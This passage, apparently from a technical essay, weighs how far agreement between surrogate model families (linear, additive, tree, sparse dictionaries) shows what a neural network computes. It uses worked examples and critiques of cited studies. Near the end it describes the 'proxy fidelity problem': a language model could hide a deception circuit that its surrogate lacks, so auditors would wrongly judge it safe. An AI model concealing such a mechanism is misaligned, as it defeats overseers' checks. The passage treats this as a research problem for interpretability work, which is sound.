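and never report a false one. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, each evaluation has at least a 40% chance of success, so five are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten inputs that may have to change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 evaluations. This fits a success rate of $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. At the same rate, 20 inputs would take about 200 million.

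Without a limit on how fast the output can change, no finite number of evaluations can prove that there is no response, because the network could respond sharply between the tested points. Other assumptions can reduce the number of evaluations needed. In *Learning non-smooth sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, Tyagi and Vybiral (2018) developed methods that use carefully chosen queries to find unknown interactions among many inputs. These methods assume that the function is a sum of terms that each involve only a few inputs. This is again an assumption about form, and a network that violates it could produce a misleading result.

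Analysts can use surrogates to choose which direct tests to run. If a tree shows an interaction between income and age, the analyst can test that one pair instead of all 1,225. Latent scaling was similarly used to check features that appeared to be new in crosscoders. Testing only what surrogates show can expose false findings, but it cannot find a property that every surrogate missed, because nothing would prompt the analyst to test for it.

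Another problem is that some properties are too vague to test as stated. An analyst testing the claim "income and age interact for this applicant" knows which evaluations to make. To test "the model uses grammar to recite the licence", the analyst must first decide which activations represent grammar, what to replace them with and how much the prediction would have to change. Two careful analysts could decide differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

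## How much does agreement between different families show?

Surrogates from two families, such as additive models and trees, do not share a form, so neither form alone can explain their agreement. This makes agreement across families better evidence about the network than agreement within one. How much better depends on how often surrogates from each family show a property when the network lacks it, and on whether these errors occur on the same networks for both families.

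### The procedure

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Define the property as something an analyst can measure on any surrogate's outputs.
2. Choose families that lean in opposite directions on the property, although each could report either answer.
3. Fit every family to the same network on the same inputs, and check that their fidelity is similar.
4. Measure the property across each family's near-best set.
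5. Compare the results.

An analyst cannot compare a weight in a linear model with the number of splits in a tree, but can flip an input of either surrogate and record how much the output changes. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, recommend judging every model in a mixed collection by the same performance measure and explaining it with the same attribution method. The choice of measure matters because, as they point out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost equal by most loss functions but lead to opposite decisions, while 0.51 and 0.99 are far apart but lead to the same decision.

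A family is useless for this comparison if its form determines whether its surrogates show interactions. Additive surrogates never show interactions, while three-leaf trees that use two inputs always do, so these two families would disagree about every network. A better pair would be additive models with optional, penalized interaction terms and trees with enough leaves to avoid false interactions, because surrogates from either family could then show interactions or leave them out.

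Choosing families by performance alone can select closely related ones. *Can we Agree?* tried 17 types of model on each of five data sets and kept the best three. On the COMPAS data, all three were boosting algorithms, which build a model by adding many small corrections in sequence. The paper also cites advice to look for consensus among models with different assumptions, but following that advice would have required a different selection rule.

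The table shows this comparison for the two networks from the earlier worked examples. Each input is again $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the property is the average change in output, ignoring its sign, when $x_2$ flips. The ranges cover every surrogate whose error is within 0.005 of the lowest in its family.

| Network | True change | Linear surrogates | Three-leaf trees |
|---|---|---|---|
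| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.10 |
| $x_1 + 0.3x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| $x_1 + 0.3x_1x_2$ | 0.6 | 0 to 0.14 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The linear surrogates alone still cannot distinguish the first network from the third, but adding the trees makes this possible. Both families show little or no effect of $x_2$ in the first network and a clear effect in the second, but they disagree about the third. Both fit the third network well, so the analyst cannot dismiss either. For the second network, the families agree only that the effect exists, because the trees understate its size by at least a third.

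In this example, comparing all the near-best trees also shows whether the interaction is real, which no single tree could show, because the trees agree on its direction only when the network has one. For $x_1+0.3x_1x_2$, $x_2$ raises the output more (or lowers it less) in every near-best tree when $x_1$ is $+1$. For the additive network, the trees disagree about the direction, like those for $x_1+x_2$ earlier.

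Researchers who study language models can rarely explore a whole near-best set. The comparisons of L1 with BatchTopK crosscoders and of cross-layer with per-layer transcoders used only a few members of each family.

### Equal fit, different shapes

Similar fidelity does not make two surrogates similar. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed a function for which a straight line and a two-leaf tree fit exactly equally well. Suppose a network computes it for inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1:

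$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,|x|^{0.366}$$

The output rises steeply near zero and then levels off. The best line has a slope of 1.27, and the best two-leaf tree outputs $-0.73$ below zero and $0.73$ above it. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04 and a fidelity score of 0.93.

| Change in $x$ | Network | Line | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $-0.05$ to $0.05$ | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| From $0.9$ to $1$ | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 |

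Each surrogate is wrong about both changes because of its form. The line has a constant effect, and the tree puts the whole effect at its threshold. But the two surrogates agree that the output tends to rise with $x$. This agreement is informative because a line could have sloped downwards and a tree could have had the higher output on the left.

Biecek and colleagues' main example has four models and three inputs. They generated 1,000 observations of

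$$y = \sin\big((3x_1+x_2)/5\big) + \text{noise},$$

in which $x_3$ plays no part but has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other inputs, which have the same correlation with one another. A linear model, a small decision tree, a random forest and a neural network all reached an $R^2$ of 0.729 on test data. All four correctly showed a strong positive effect of $x_1$, but they disagreed about the rest. The tree ignored $x_2$, while the neural network treated it as just as important as $x_1$. The forest gave $x_3$ a positive effect about half as large as that of $x_1$, the neural network gave it an effect that changed direction, and the linear model gave it a slight negative one.

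Three of the four models therefore used an input that has no effect on the outcome, so a majority vote between families would have been wrong. However, Biecek and colleagues designed the data and chose the settings so that the models' performance would match. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

It also differs from a comparison of surrogates because the four models, which learned from noisy data, are four different functions. The forest uses $x_3$, so an explanation that includes $x_3$ is correct about the forest. Surrogates of a single network are all meant to describe the same function, so if two disagree about whether it uses $x_3$, at least one is wrong about the network.

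### How much the second family adds

The ratio that measures the strength of a consensus also applies to several families. Suppose a family's surrogates show a property for 90% of the networks that have it and 60% of those that lack it. An analyst who starts from even odds and finds the property in the surrogates should multiply those odds by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, which gives a probability of 60%.

The analyst might then check ten members of the family and find that all of them show the property. If the members are always wrong together, the other nine add no evidence to the first, and the probability stays at 60%. Treating the ten results as independent would give odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and a probability of 98%.

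Now suppose that surrogates from a second family also show the property for 90% of the networks that have it, but for only 10% of those that lack it, and that the two families' errors are independent. If the second family shows the property too, the odds that the network has it rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times 9 = 13.5$.

| What the analyst sees | Probability of the property |
|---|---|
| The first family reports it | 60% |
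| Ten members of the first family report it, erring together | 60% |
| The same ten, wrongly treated as independent | 98% |
| The first family and an independent one with the same error rates report it | 69% |
| The first family and the second family report it | 93% |
| The first family reports it, but the second does not | 14% |

Most of the rise to 93% comes from the second family's low rate of false reports. Its report alone would have given 90%. A family with the same error rates as the first would have added much less, even if its errors were fully independent. The procedure therefore uses families with opposite biases, because a report of a property is stronger evidence when it comes from a family that tends to miss that property.

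Independence matters less in this example than it may seem. Suppose the overlap is as large as possible, so that the second family makes false reports only for networks where the first does too. Both then report the property for 10% of the networks that lack it. If their correct reports are still independent, both report it for 81% of the networks that have it. When both report the property, the odds that the network has it are therefore 8.1 to 1, a probability of 89%. Overlap matters far more when both families often make false reports.

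Analysts have to estimate these rates, for example by fitting both families to networks built to lack the property. If a family produces no false reports on 20 such networks, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 networks, the limit falls to 3%. These limits hold only if the test networks resemble the one under study.

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about scientific models. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* replies to Harris's criticism of agreement between models by arguing that agreement can raise confidence in a result somewhat without meeting any condition of independence. Justifying high confidence, however, requires showing that the result is independent of every false assumption in the models. For surrogates, agreement could therefore support a modest rise in confidence, such as the one from 50% to 60%, but high confidence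 would require evidence about everything the families have in common.

That evidence can be misleading. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a study of the first image of a black hole, describes cases in which tests prove less independent than people had thought, because shared assumptions had made their results converge. Surrogates from different families may share the inputs, the fidelity measure and the attribution method. The next section covers the errors this can cause.

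Independence may also be the wrong way to think about diversity. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* finds the usual formal definitions of diversity unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. For surrogates, this suggests asking what else could explain the agreement seen so far. If all the linear surrogates leave out an input, one rival explanation is that the input's effects cancel on average. A tree can test that explanation because it can show an effect on one side of a split, but another linear method cannot, however different its training algorithm.

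### Trees and linear models on 24 data sets

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared feature attributions from different model families on 24 data sets, from medical records to physics measurements. For each data set and each of three seeds, the study trained three boosting models, a random forest and a logistic regression, which is a linear model whose output is converted into a probability. It kept the test cases that all five models put in the same category, 68.3% on average. For each of these cases, it computed every model's SHAP values and used rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of models ranked the inputs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

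| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two boosting programs | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| A boosting program and the random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Any tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Across all 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for a tree-based model paired with logistic regression. Replacing logistic regression with other linear methods made little difference. Six linear variants had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another but only 0.39 to 0.47 with the tree-based models.

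Thackshanaramana took 200 people from census data whom a boosting model (XGBoost) and a logistic regression had put in the same income category. XGBoost's main inputs were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and not the other.

The study concludes that the disagreement comes from the difference between families, which it calls hypothesis classes, and not from randomness in training. Its main evidence is an experiment on 20 data sets in which every model had the same training and test cases. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every data set, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369.

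The perfect correlation probably has a simpler explanation. According to its documentation, XGBoost by default uses all the rows and columns of the data for every tree, so changing the seed may change nothing. Thackshanaramana used default settings in the main study. If this experiment did too, it probably compared each XGBoost model with an identical copy, and would not show how much randomness in training matters. The average of 0.676 between different tree-based programs is a fairer measure of agreement within the family, and the gap between it and 0.415 is much smaller than the gap between 1.000 and 0.369.

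Neural networks are a better test because their training is random. In one comparison, two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than a neural network and a tree-based model (0.509). Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this does not fit the main conclusion well and attributes it to different training runs settling on different solutions. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the units temporarily switched off during training. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the agreement between attributions the most.

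### What the study means for surrogates

Thackshanaramana trained all the models on data, so they were not surrogates of one network. The models also only had to predict the same label. If one model gives an applicant a 95% chance of repaying a loan and another gives 55%, both approve the loan, but their SHAP values have to add up to very different totals. Logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models, and its weaker fit may explain some of the disagreement.

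Matching the network's scores would have limited how much the surrogates' SHAP values could differ, because SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs. Suppose a surrogate's score is within $\delta$ of the network's on every input, including the altered inputs that SHAP creates. The earlier bound on the effect of a flip then applies to each step of the SHAP calculation, so each SHAP value is within $2\delta$ of the network's. The SHAP values of two surrogates that meet this condition can therefore differ by at most $4\delta$, whatever families the surrogates belong to. With $\delta=0.01$, a tree and a linear surrogate could differ by at most 0.04 on any SHAP value.

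When two surrogates of one network have clearly different SHAP values, at least one of them must therefore be further from the network at some points. The analyst can look for those points and run the network on them. Rank correlations are less helpful because they give the order of two trivial features as much weight as the order of two important ones, so they can be low even when the SHAP values are almost the same. One of the 24 data sets has 856 features. But trivial features cannot explain the whole result, since 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features.

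The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five data sets, the average correlation was 0.658 for two tree-based models and 0.580 for a tree-based and a linear one, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP in the main study. LIME's linear surrogates hide some of the differences between the models.

According to a theorem in the study, the gap persists with unlimited data if the true function contains an interaction and disappears if it does not. The second part cannot be right in general. Suppose the true function is $x_1^2+x_2$, with independent inputs spread evenly around zero. It has no interactions, but the best linear model gives $x_1$ no weight, because the fall on one side of zero cancels the rise on the other. A large tree would give $x_1$ substantial credit. A curved effect of a single input can therefore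 make the two families disagree, so their disagreement does not prove that there is an interaction.

Despite these problems, the comparison shows that tree-based and linear models often produce different attributions for the same decision. This matters because agreement between the two families would be weak evidence if they agreed about almost everything. To calculate how strong the evidence is, an analyst would also need to know how often the families agree on a false claim. The study could not measure this because it had no true attributions to check against.

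### A reliability score dominated by trees

Thackshanaramana proposes a score for deciding whether to trust the explanation of a particular case. It is the average rank correlation over all pairs of $k$ models that give the case the same label:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}$$

A score above 0.7 means the explanation is probably stable, and a score below 0.5 means nobody should treat any single explanation as definitive.

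The score gives every pair the same weight, so it depends on which models the analyst happens to include. Five models make ten pairs, and with four tree-based models, six of those pairs contain only trees. If the trees agree perfectly but have correlations of just 0.25 with the linear model, the score is

$$\frac{6\times1 + 4\times0.25}{10} = 0.7.$$

That score is at the threshold for a trustworthy explanation, although the two families have little in common. Adding more tree-based models makes the problem worse. With nine tree-based models and one linear model, 36 of the 45 pairs contain only tree-based models, so the score could be 0.8 even if the linear model's ranking were unrelated to the others. Treating that score as agreement between families is the same mistake as treating ten surrogates that err together as independent.

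To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with scores above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with scores below 0.5. These predictions are useful, but if each model took a turn as the fifth, four of the five were tree-based, so the test mainly measured whether another tree would agree. The thresholds also came from the same data sets as the test. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

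The score would be more useful for comparing families if the analyst averaged the correlations separately for each pair of families and reported the lowest average. In the example above, that would be 0.25, and adding more trees that behaved like the first four would not raise it.

### Near-best sets that mix families

*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) pools the families before looking for near-best models. The name combines "Rashomon" with CASH, an abbreviation for choosing a learning algorithm and its settings together. A CASHomon set contains models from several families whose error is close to that of the best model in any of them. Ewald and colleagues set the tolerance to 5% of the best model's error. Because the same limit applies to every family, one that fits poorly may have no models in the set. The definition also includes only models that a family's training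 program produces under some choice of settings, which leaves out many others that would fit just as well.

Testing every setting to find the set would be slow. Ewald and colleagues considered 8,000 settings for each learning algorithm, or 48,000 in total for some data sets, and scoring one setting meant training 100 models on different parts of the data. Their search method, TruVaRImp, starts by testing a random sample of settings, then uses a statistical model to predict the error of all the others, with a margin of uncertainty for each. It accepts a setting if the whole margin lies below the limit and rejects it if the whole margin lies above. The limit is uncertain at first because it depends on the best model, which the search has not yet identified. The method therefore chooses each new test to reduce the uncertainty about settings that might be the best and settings that might lie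 on either side of the limit.

For the COMPAS data, the team compared the mixed set with a near-best set of only sparse decision trees, found with the program by Xin and colleagues. They had converted the data to yes/no inputs, including whether a defendant has no prior convictions. They measured each input's importance by scrambling its values, and scaled the results so that each model's most important input scored 1. The input for no prior convictions usually scored close to 0 or close to 1 in the set of trees, while most models in the mixed set gave it between 0.25 and 0.6.

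The sparsity of the trees is a plausible reason. Another input records whether the defendant has more than three prior convictions, and its importance in the trees also ranged from 0 to 1. A tree with few splits may have room for only one of these related inputs, while a larger model can use both. An analyst who saw only the trees might conclude that good models either depend heavily on the absence of convictions or ignore it, but most of the models in the mixed set do neither.

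However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the family. Each set had its own reference model, and the one for the trees was less accurate, so the trees had to meet a lower standard. On another data set, Monk 2, this standard was so low that some "near-best" trees predicted worse than a constant guess, although a neural network could solve the task perfectly. For COMPAS, a fairer test would compare only the models in the mixed set, which all met the same limit. That set includes 52 single trees, 66 neural networks and 178 XGBoost models.

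Those numbers depend on how many settings the analyst tried and how often different settings produced nearly the same model, so they shouldn't be treated as votes. More than half of the COMPAS set comes from XGBoost, so a pooled average would mostly describe XGBoost. As with the reliability score, the analyst should summarise each family separately before comparing them.

A search across several model families can return models from only one. In three of the nine tasks that Ewald and colleagues studied, only one family met the limit. On the bicycle rental data, all 346 models came from XGBoost, so any agreement among them was within a single family.

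To use this method on surrogates, an analyst would fit the models to the network's outputs. The shared limit would then keep every family equally close to the network, as the procedure requires. If no model in one family met the limit, raising the limit until one did would also admit worse surrogates from the other families. It may be better to keep the limit and report that the comparison was impossible. If the additive models failed, for instance, this would be some evidence of interactions, provided that their curves were flexible enough and the search was thorough.

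## When do different families share an error, and when does their disagreement mislead?

Surrogates from different families can make the same mistake if the analyst prepared them the same way, for example by fitting them all to the same inputs. Disagreement between families can also mislead, because it does not always mean one of them is wrong about the network.

### The same sample of inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of nested brackets. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and the network had to predict which type would close next. It did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements that were not in its training data. On sequences nested more than ten deep, it was about 75%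 accurate.

The second attention layer compares lists of 32 numbers, one or more for each position in the sequence, to find which bracket to close. The researchers simplified these lists in two ways. Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, while clustering replaced each list with the nearest of a limited number of typical lists. Both methods used the same 1,000 training sequences.

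On familiar arrangements, a simplified version of the network needed only four dimensions to match nearly 100% of the network's predictions. On unfamiliar ones, the network was still almost always right, but the simplified version often predicted something else. Clustering had the same weakness. An analyst using either method would have wrongly expected the network to fail on unfamiliar arrangements, and the agreement between the methods would have made this conclusion more convincing.

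One prominent pattern in the lists was whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Both simplifications kept this pattern but lost some of the finer differences between depths, which the network needed for unfamiliar arrangements. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that did not depend on any sample, in which the layer attended only to the highest-scoring position. It matched the network on unfamiliar arrangements and was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting, so it differed from the network in the opposite direction from the other two. Adding it to the comparison would have revealed their shared error.

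In larger networks trained on Java code, dimensionality reduction matched the network's predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seems to help copy such names left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java. In a third task, turning instructions into commands, both simplifications had a small gap on longer sequences but none on a new verb.

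Different kinds of sparse dictionaries can fail for the same reason. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested transcoders and SAEs on unfamiliar text. The activations varied along different directions in the new text, so the existing dictionaries fitted them less well. In one test, on prompts designed to elicit false statements, splicing in the transcoder changed GPT-2's prediction loss by 0.047, and splicing in the SAE changed it by 0.041. Adjusting the dictionaries' output directions using about 2,000 activations from the new text reduced these changes to 0.001 and 0.002. The improvement was smaller for another model, Pythia-1.4B.

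The adjustment also changed what some features appeared to do. On a prompt that leads to the word "American", the three main features of the original transcoder favoured other words over nationalities. After the adjustment, the same features had the same activations but favoured nationalities.

An analyst can prevent agreement caused by a shared sample by fitting the families to different samples, or by including a simplification that needs no sample. The analyst should also measure fidelity on kinds of input that were not used to fit any of the surrogates.

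### The same loss

Suppose a network's activations consist of two numbers, $a$ and $0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability. The next layer multiplies the second number by ten and adds it to the first, so the output is $a+b$. One surrogate keeps the single direction in which the activations vary most, and another sorts the activations into two clusters. Both keep $a$ and discard $b$. Each explains $1/1.01$, or 99%, of the variation in the activations but only half of the variation in the output.

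Trained networks can have similar imbalances. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network that computes several features may represent some more strongly because they are simpler, more common or learned earlier. Lampinen argues in *Representation biases* (2025) that this can bias several standard analyses, including principal components, regression and comparisons of which inputs produce similar activations. Although these methods differ, they can all neglect a weak signal that matters to the computation.

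The remedy is to fit at least one surrogate to the effect on the network's output. In the example, a surrogate with a single direction could then preserve $a+b$ exactly.

The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of two families. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler surrogate that keeps only the most active neurons of the original layer and adds a trained linear correction. On Gemma 3 4B, the simpler surrogate matched the language model's predictions more closely, while the transcoders matched the layer's output more closely. An analyst who required high fidelity could therefore reject either family, depending on the measure.

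### The same description of the inputs

Suppose a network's output rises by 0.1 for each year of a person's age, and ages are spread evenly between 20 and 60. The analyst gives the surrogates only one column, recording whether the person is over 40. The best linear, additive and tree surrogates are then all the same function. Its output jumps by 2 at age 40, and its fidelity score is 0.75. The families' apparent agreement on an age limit comes from the analyst's choice of column. If the analyst moved the boundary to 35, the jump would move to 35 and still be 2.

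Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that SHAP explanations also depend on how the analyst represents the inputs (*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*). Refitting the surrogates with the original values or different boundaries would reveal the false age limit.

Methods that alter inputs can fail together for a related reason. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) pointed out that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation plots all replace one input and leave the others unchanged. When inputs are correlated, this creates unrealistic cases, and the model must extrapolate because it had little or no similar data to learn from. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate this extrapolation.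 One of them, conditional model reliance, takes the other inputs into account when it scrambles a value.

### The same idea of what a concept is

SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and principal components all describe activations as sums of fixed directions. The idea that networks represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that some studies rely on the hypothesis only implicitly, to justify their methods. It argues that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, data set and definition of the feature.

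*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is "almost certainly false" that all features in transformer language models are linear directions, although directions approximate some features well. So if several of these methods split a concept into separate directions, their agreement is weak evidence that the network does the same.

An analyst can remove this cause of shared error by adding a family that represents curves or regions, but dropping every restriction would go too far. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied tests that look for an algorithm inside a network by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, which most researchers do with a linear map. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily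 complex, so every algorithm would pass the test. It is better to relax the linear assumption gradually and to state which maps are allowed.

### A fidelity limit that removes a family

Requiring every surrogate to be about equally faithful makes a comparison fairer, but it can also remove the only family that would have disagreed. Suppose a network has many smooth effects and one interaction. Additive surrogates follow the smooth effects closely but miss the interaction, with an error of 0.09. Trees show the interaction but approximate the smooth effects in steps, with an error of 0.10. If the error limit is 5% above the lowest error, or 0.0945, the trees are excluded and the remaining additive surrogates all agree in showing no interaction.

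The CASHomon study, which mixed several families of models trained on data, used a limit of this kind. Ewald and colleagues included optimal sparse trees in the search on five data sets, but these trees met the limit only on COMPAS. On breast cancer and car evaluation, no tree-based model of any kind met it. The models that met it on breast cancer looked diverse because they included 234 logistic regressions and 130 neural networks, but they could not show what trees would have found.

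On the Monk 2 data, a neural network made no errors. A 5% margin on zero error is still zero, so only models that also made no errors qualified. The models that qualified agreed about the importance of every input, but Ewald and colleagues suggest that the search may have found the same model several times.

They did not study how the choice of limit affects which families remain. An analyst can check this by trying several limits. It also helps to report each excluded family's lowest error and what its best members showed.

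### When families seem to contradict each other

If a surrogate family's form rules out a property, the family's failure to show that property is not evidence that the network lacks it. This limitation is easy to see in additive surrogates but less obvious in Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoders. They chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a feature that detects each one. The text that most strongly activated the selected feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoders and close to zero for neurons.

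A layer has a fixed number of neurons, while a transcoder can have a feature for each of many phrases. The result therefore shows that single neurons do not specialise in these phrases, but the network could still represent a phrase across several neurons. The transcoder features do not prove that it does, because training can produce false features for common patterns, as with Olah's repeated data point. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the network represents the phrases.

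The evidence is stronger for features that both families share. Some transcoder features closely match the input and output directions of a single neuron. In late layers, these features alone matched the network's Jacobian about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached only about 0.05. In most of the transcoders tested, the matching features also made up most of the features that recurred with a new seed. However, neurons are part of the network, so this partly compares a surrogate with the network itself, not just with another surrogate. Features without a matching neuron may also be useful. In one example, three neurons responded to red but also to unrelated things, while transcoder features that combined a few neurons responded only to red.

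The families may also disagree because one is less faithful to the network. Overall fidelity is a poor guide to which one, because a surrogate may fit better on average but worse on the inputs where the families differ. The analyst should run the network on those inputs and compare its outputs with each surrogate's. For claims about internal features, the analyst should measure how closely the surrogate matches the network's predictions if the claim is about what affects the network's behaviour, or the layer's output if the claim is about what information the layer passes on.

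Two surrogates can also describe the same function in different terms. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote additive models with interactions in a standard form that left their predictions unchanged, and found large differences, including contradictions, between the effects the models showed before and after. Comparing the surrogates' outputs first would keep an analyst from mistaking such a difference for a disagreement about the network's behaviour.

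Rival accounts of a mechanism can be harder to reconcile. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Their account used matrices that represent the permutations. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated their experiments on permutations of five and six objects but explained the results with cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related permutations.

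*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then showed that both accounts had missed much of the networks' structure, and proposed a fuller account that covers both. The researchers tested it by using it to prove minimum levels of accuracy for the networks with less computation than checking every input. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the rest did not fit the account. The two earlier accounts had therefore differed in substance, but both were incomplete.

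The following table gives a rule for each pattern:

| Pattern | How to read it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All families that could have shown otherwise agree | Evidence for the shared finding, unless the families share another cause of error | Change the sample, loss, input columns or type of concept |
| One family differs, but its form forces its result | No evidence from that family | Leave it out |
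| One family differs and fits worse on the inputs in question | Probably an error in that family | Run the network on those inputs |
| Families fit equally well but predict different outputs | At least one is wrong somewhere | Run the network where they differ most |
| Families give the same outputs but describe them differently | No disagreement about behaviour; the mechanism remains open | Use common definitions, then intervene in the network |
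| Only one family meets the fidelity limit | Agreement within one family | Report what the excluded families showed |

### Unanimity or weights

Laberge and colleagues make only claims on which all good models agree, and this rule could extend to models from several families. It needs no estimates of error rates, and one linear model that disagrees is enough to rule out a claim, even if ten similar trees support it. Adding a family can only remove claims, so an analyst cannot create support for a claim by adding favourable models.

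But if every family must agree, a single family that cannot show a property would block every claim that the property exists. Requiring agreement is also less cautious about claims of absence, because families that all tend to miss interactions can easily agree that there are none.

The alternative is to weight each family by how much its result depends on whether the network has the property. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds that a network has an interaction and fits three families:

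- Additive surrogates never show interactions, so their result multiplies the odds by 1.
- Trees show an interaction for 90% of networks that have one and 60% of those that do not, which multiplies the odds by 1.5.
- Additive surrogates with optional interaction terms show one for 70% and 5%, which multiplies the odds by 14.

If the trees and the surrogates with optional terms both show an interaction, and their errors are independent, the odds that the network has that interaction are 21 to 1, a probability of 95%. Requiring every surrogate to agree would have prevented any claim of an interaction, because purely additive surrogates cannot represent one.

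The weights in this approach are only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the 5% came from one false result on 20 test networks, the true rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The probability would then fall to 83%. Shared causes of error would reduce it further, because the families' mistakes would no longer be independent.

A reasonable compromise is to exclude families whose form determines the result and require all the others to agree. Weighting the families is better when the analyst has measured their error rates on networks similar to the one under study.

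### The proxy fidelity problem

Neither rule settles whether a surrogate uses the same mechanism as the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem and lists it as an open problem. In its example, researchers find no "deception circuit" in a surrogate and want to conclude that the language model is safe. The model might still have one, because it can produce the same outputs by a different computation. The review recommends stating exactly what was searched, for instance only the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores.

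One of the two ways forward that Barez and colleagues suggest is to derive a limit on how much the surrogate's internal computation can differ from the network's, given how well it reconstructs the network's activations. This would be difficult. A cross-layer transcoder perfectly reproduced both layers of the XOR network discussed earlier but skipped a step of the computation. A useful limit would therefore need further assumptions about the surrogate or the network.

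Their other suggestion is interchange interventions. The analyst replaces a feature's value in the surrogate with its value from another input, makes the matching replacement in the network, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. This could expose a skipped step, and researchers could also train surrogates to pass it. But finding the matching replacement requires a map between the surrogate's features and the network. Sutter and colleagues' proof applies to such maps, so passing the test is informative only if the analyst has restricted the map. The usual restriction is the same linear assumption that most sparse surrogates already make.
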